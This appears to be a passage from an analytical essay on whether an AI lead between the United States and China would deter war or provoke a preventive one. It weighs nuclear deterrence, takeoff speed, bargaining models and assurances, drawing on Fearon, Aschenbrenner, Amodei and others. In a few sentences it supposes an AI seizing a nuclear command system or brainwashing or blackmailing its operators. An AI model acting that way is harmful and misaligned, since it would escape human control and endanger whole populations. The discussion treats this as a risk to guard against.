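Many researchers expect some acceleration in technological progress eventually. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. Even this forecast allows years for the effects to spread beyond AI.

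Military power would probably shift more slowly than AI capabilities. Fearon points out that building even a brilliantly designed drone swarm still takes factories and many small production decisions, and that armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. The people making those decisions have conflicting interests, which more intelligence can't simply remove. Stokes similarly argues that AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance, and that attempts to convert it into power might sometimes fail.

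These delays give a rival more time. Suppose an AI advance takes three months, and a rival notices it only once it is complete. The rival's chance of winning a war then falls evenly from 60% to 20% over 18 months, as the other side builds and deploys new weapons. If the rival needs six months to respond, its chance will still be about 47% when it is ready, and it will do better by fighting than by waiting. The AI advance is too fast for the rival to stop, but it gives early warning of the military shift.

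Cyber operations are the main exception because a developer can copy software almost immediately. Fearon says that a side that could disable its rival's command and communications systems while protecting its own might make its conventional forces much more effective in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic, but if it is, a few months could be enough to change who would win a conventional war. If the advantage depended on new missiles, drones or ships instead, even a rival that had missed the entire takeoff would probably still have time to attack.

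## Would a decisive AI lead deter war or provoke it?

A rival with time to attack would still have to decide whether to do it. Some advocates of American AI development expect that a big enough lead would keep the peace, since few governments start wars they are sure to lose. Whether it would depends on whether an AI lead could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, and on what each side would do while the lead was growing or might disappear.

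### The case for a commanding lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for American superiority in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that countries with it would dominate countries without it. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was fast.

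He expected such a lead to work even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

"We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence," he wrote. He feared a close race in which both countries kept inventing weapons that upset deterrence and neither dared to slow down for safety. He had little hope for a treaty, because each side would gain too much by breaking it.

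The statistics on unequal states give some support to Aschenbrenner's fear of close races. But the United States would have to move from a close race to a commanding lead, and the bargaining models predict preventive war during that transition. The lead Aschenbrenner describes makes the problem worse because it would threaten rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack before that happens.

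In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, mainly so that safety work could keep up, and argued that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead, Amodei warned, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

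This argument concerns the danger of a Chinese lead, but an American lead could look just as dangerous to Beijing. Bauschard warns that China might think its time to act was running out. He also asks which aspect of AI the lead would be in. The United States could have the best model while China used AI in more of its factories, and it would be impossible to tell from either fact who would win a war.

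### Could AI cancel out nuclear weapons?

Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that an AI lead could be decisive. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Better drones and a bigger economy don't remove that threat. To escape it, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

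A disarming strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, airborne bomber and buried store of warheads before any could be used. Thousands of devices would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher. Fearon adds that even an AGI could not reliably estimate the probability of success, because there would be no real tests to learn from.

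The defender could also make the task harder by building decoys or hiding weapons in the oceans, in space or inside the attacker's own country. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

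A cyberattack might disable a rival's nuclear command system, but probably only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could reduce the danger by isolating the system more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a disarming strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can multiply the objects a defence has to track. A desperate government might also smuggle in small nuclear devices, the way smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

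In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger agrees that AGI would not protect a country from nuclear retaliation, and also gives reasons to doubt the comparison with the Gulf War. An AGI-equipped force might crush an army unprepared for modern war, but its advantage over an advanced military without AGI would be smaller. Advanced militaries adapt quickly, as both sides in Ukraine have with jammers and nets against drones. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, so even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not let a country win everyday disputes.

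These arguments are persuasive about a full disarming strike, because the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the defender's weapons, and the defender needs only a few to survive. They are less reassuring about partial improvements in first-strike capability. Fearon accepts that AGI could reduce the damage a rival could inflict after a first strike. He thinks a planned attack would still be unlikely, but he worries more about preemption during a crisis. A threatened state could also create new dangers by trying to protect its weapons, for example by hiding them abroad or programming missiles so that nobody could recall them.

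### Crises decided by risk

In the running example, retaliation makes a state with a large lead willing to concede much more to avoid war. If the stronger state has a 95% chance of winning the remaining 90 and would lose 10 in a war, it would leave its rival up to 14.5 to avoid fighting. If retaliation raises its losses to 60, war is worth only 85.5 − 60 = 25.5 to it, so it would concede up to 64.5, even though it is just as likely to win. With losses above 85.5, it would give up the entire 90.

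The weaker state can't simply demand 64.5, because a nuclear war would be a disaster for it too. Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent.

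Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, on the scale used in the example. The stronger state values a province at 30, but the weaker state values keeping it at 200 because it thinks losing it would bring down its government. The stronger state gains by standing firm only if the risk of nuclear war is below 30/1,030, or about 3%. The weaker state would accept a risk of up to 200/1,200, or about 17%.

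An AI lead that halved the damage the stronger state would suffer would raise the highest risk it would accept to just under 6%. The lead would have to cut that damage from 1,000 to 150 for the stronger state to match the weaker state's resolve. If the weaker state valued the province at only 10, however, it would accept a risk of no more than 1%, and the stronger state would win without a lead. A lead is therefore most likely to change the outcome when both sides care roughly equally about what is at stake, and least likely when the weaker state's survival is at stake.

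North Korea is Fearon's main real-world example. It has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, 7% that of the United States and 2% that of China. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined major power. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it hasn't been able to invade safely or make North Korea give up its bombs.

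North Korea's example is good evidence that a huge advantage in wealth and weapons does not always make other countries obey. It is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons specifically, because North Korea's ability to bombard Seoul helped deter an American strike in 1994, before it had tested a nuclear bomb. North Korea has also never faced an opponent with AGI.

An AI lead could still matter in smaller wars. Fearon thinks it might help a state take territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to keep, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. For instance, Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it capture Nagorno-Karabakh. Such opportunities could make the leading state more willing to fight, even if its rival's core territory remained safe.

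### What leaders believe about the lead

The obvious objection to Fearon is that superintelligence might find a way around nuclear weapons that nobody can yet imagine. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He responds to the suggestion that an AI could take over a nuclear command system by saying that the system should be disconnected from outside networks. He has no answer if an AI could still brainwash or blackmail the system's operators, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among a country's worst problems if an AI could do that.

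Fearon argues that assuming AGI has unlimited powers makes planning impossible. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the rational response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere rather than race to get it first, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He also identifies limits that should apply to any intelligence. For instance, an AI can't predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by a secret coin toss.

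This is a good objection to basing policy on imagined weapons, but it doesn't show that such weapons are impossible. Speed could also undermine one part of Fearon's case, because countermeasures take time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A century of expected progress would then happen by 2040. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

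The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, and faster science could help countries hide their forces as well as find their rivals' forces. Even so, it shows that a country cannot assume its present forces will stay safe for as long as it planned. A takeoff lasting only months would give the rival little time to change its forces, but it would also give the leader little time to build the sensors and interceptors it needed. Methods that need hardly any new hardware, such as cyberattacks and the manipulation of people, are the most worrying exceptions to this limit on the leader.

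Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than how fast AGI approaches or what it can really do. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same reason to attack as one that was right. Claims like Aschenbrenner's could therefore make war more likely even if they are wrong about the weapons.

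Mueller points to Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same desperation. But they might also be content to follow closely behind, copy American advances and put them to better use. Or they might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, an attack could leave China worse off.

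The threat of nuclear retaliation should make such an attack less likely, because it protects the leading state too. In an earlier version of the example, a declining state expected a secret shift to take away nearly everything in dispute, plus its independence, which it valued at 100. It would attack if it thought the shift was more than about 7% likely. If retaliation raised its losses in a war today from 10 to 60 and the other figures stayed the same, that threshold would rise to 39%. The declining state could then be much more suspicious without attacking, but it would still attack if it was sure enough that the shift was coming.

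Mueller is fairly optimistic about preventing a major war, because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks and the harm would be obvious. Limited or covert attacks are harder to deter, since an attacker may hope to escape blame. If the United States is ahead and its rival is insecure, he advises it not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He concedes that the government has less influence over beliefs about this potential than companies and individuals who attract investment by making AGI sound transformative. In later work, he and Frelinger similarly argue that states enter an all-out race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that this race poses serious risks for the United States itself.

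### The leader's own reason to attack

Most discussion of preventive war over AI concerns the state that is behind. But a state that has just acquired AGI becomes the declining state if its rivals are about to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash consider both possibilities, using a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and three scenarios in which pressure for such a war might lead to one. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about "preventive attacks", a broader term that could include a strike on a rival's AI project without a wider war.

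Bargaining theory suggests some reasons for this difference. Before anyone has AGI, a rival may doubt that it is possible, that the other side will get it first or that it will matter much. A state that already has AGI knows it can be built and has seen some of what it can do. That state would also attack from a position of strength, and may expect to lose little. Debs and Monteiro found that expecting to lose little makes states readier to attack on suspicion.

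The running example shows when a monopoly is dangerous. The leading state has a 95% chance of winning a war today. A total of 90 is in dispute, with 10 at issue now and 80 later. If the leader keeps its lead, it will bargain over the later 80 with the same 95% chance of winning. If its rival catches up, each side will have a 50% chance. The table assumes that the rival offers all of the first 10 to keep the peace, and that any later settlement falls at the middle of the bargaining range.

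| Each side's losses in a war | Value of war now to the leader | Value of peace if the lead lasts | Value of peace if the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.5 | 83 | 50 |
| 60, because of nuclear retaliation | 25.5 | 58 | 50 |

The leader prefers war only when its advantage is large enough to prevent effective retaliation but it expects its rival to catch up. If its lead is permanent, it gains more by bargaining than by fighting. Even a temporary lead is too dangerous to exploit if the rival can retaliate effectively.

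This weakens the claim that a completed shift ends the danger. The shift to AGI might be over in three months, but a second shift would follow as rivals caught up. The leader could foresee this second shift and act before it started, so the speed of the leader's own rise would not protect its rival. In the race described earlier, the follower reached each milestone six months after the leader. If the first version of AGI can already protect a country from attack, a leader that wanted to keep its monopoly would have only six months to act.

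The gap in capabilities can also keep growing while the follower stays six months behind. In that case the follower may never catch up militarily, and the leader has less reason to attack. On this view, a fast takeoff is safer if it produces a lasting advantage than if it produces a brief one.

Uncertainty could also restrain the leader. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They think even a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to gamble on it. The American atomic monopoly of 1945–49 is also mildly encouraging. The United States expected to lose it and did not attack, though it lacked an overwhelming advantage over the Soviet army.

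Some proposals for peace through superiority would still require the leader to defend its position. *Situational Awareness* argued that the United States should use its lead to enforce AI safety rules on the rest of the world, as with nuclear nonproliferation, which Aschenbrenner thought American military power ultimately upheld. If rivals refused to accept these rules, the United States would have to let its monopoly end or threaten force to preserve it. By threatening force, it would be trying to compel its rivals, which is usually harder than deterring them.

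### Assurances and the time to give them

A rival would have less reason to fear an American lead if the United States could convince the rival that its survival was not at risk. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and see it as in America's own interest, because its purpose is to protect the United States from a preventive attack. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to preserve stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

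A government might try to reassure its rival with costly signals, which either show that it has peaceful intentions or ensure that it would suffer for breaking a promise. It could instead offer what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make exploiting the advantage very difficult or even impossible.

The simplest costly signal is a public promise. The president could declare that the United States would use powerful AI only in ways that respected other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise and wait until it was strong enough to break it. American voters might not punish their leaders for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, which might not matter much to a state that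 no longer needed their cooperation.

In the running example, a state that could take all 90 instead of keeping an agreed 30 would gain 60 by breaking its promise. A penalty of 70 would deter it today. If AGI made the state ten times richer, the same penalty might matter only as much as a penalty of 7 does now.

Patell and Guest also discuss measures the United States could begin without major technical breakthroughs. These include diplomacy, writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how AI systems should behave, and hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Other measures concern who may use the systems, how the government uses them internally, and its legal powers to go to war. More speculative ideas include escrow mechanisms, "active shields" and capabilities that degrade automatically.

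Measures that limit what the leader can do address the commitment problem more directly than promises do, but rivals have to be able to check them. For example, a specification that tells an AI to respect sovereignty is reassuring only if rivals know that the government is using that version and can't secretly replace it. Letting rivals check could also reveal how the system works, which could help them catch up or attack it.

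It may also be unclear whose promise counts. American companies are developing the most advanced systems, but the government could buy or take control of them. Foreign officials may also see little difference between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which created the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company's promise might therefore do little to reassure Beijing unless the government made it too.

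Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that actions count for more than words. On a related point, a freelance policy adviser argued in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that the hostile language in Amodei's essay made Chinese participation in talks unrealistic. Mueller suggests that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Joint AI projects or technology exchanges could work this way, though sharing technology would also reduce the lead.

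A rival may need less reassurance if it expects the lead to be temporary, because the United States would have to hold back only until the rival caught up. But if the United States expects the same, it has a reason to attack before its advantage disappears, which may make a promise of restraint harder to keep.

The rival's uncertainty also reduces the risk of war only while it lasts. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined probability is 15%, well below the 39% threshold calculated above. If a visible takeoff convinced China that the United States was certain to get such an advantage, the probability would rise to 50%, even though China's view of American intentions hadn't changed. The United States would then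 have to bring China's estimate of American hostility below 39% while China still had time to attack.

A very fast takeoff would leave the United States little time to give its rival credible assurances. A president can make a public promise in a day, but a reputation for restraint takes years to build, and governments would need time to agree on inspections and redesign hardware. If the takeoff lasted three months, most of these assurances would have to be in place before it began. They would also be easiest to give then, because the rival would still be uncertain and the United States would have less to gain by breaking them.

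Even if the AI takeoff were too fast for China to stop, China would keep its nuclear weapons for at least some time. After the takeoff, the leading country would therefore still have to persuade China quickly that submitting was safe, at the point when the leader's promises would be hardest to believe.

Slowing AI development could give governments more time to negotiate and test assurances. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly improve safety. In his November essay, he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments clear up a false alarm but would not commit either to restraint. Slower development would also give China more time to prepare an attack. And if American companies slowed down by as much as Amodei would allow, they would use up the lead that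 made the assurances necessary.
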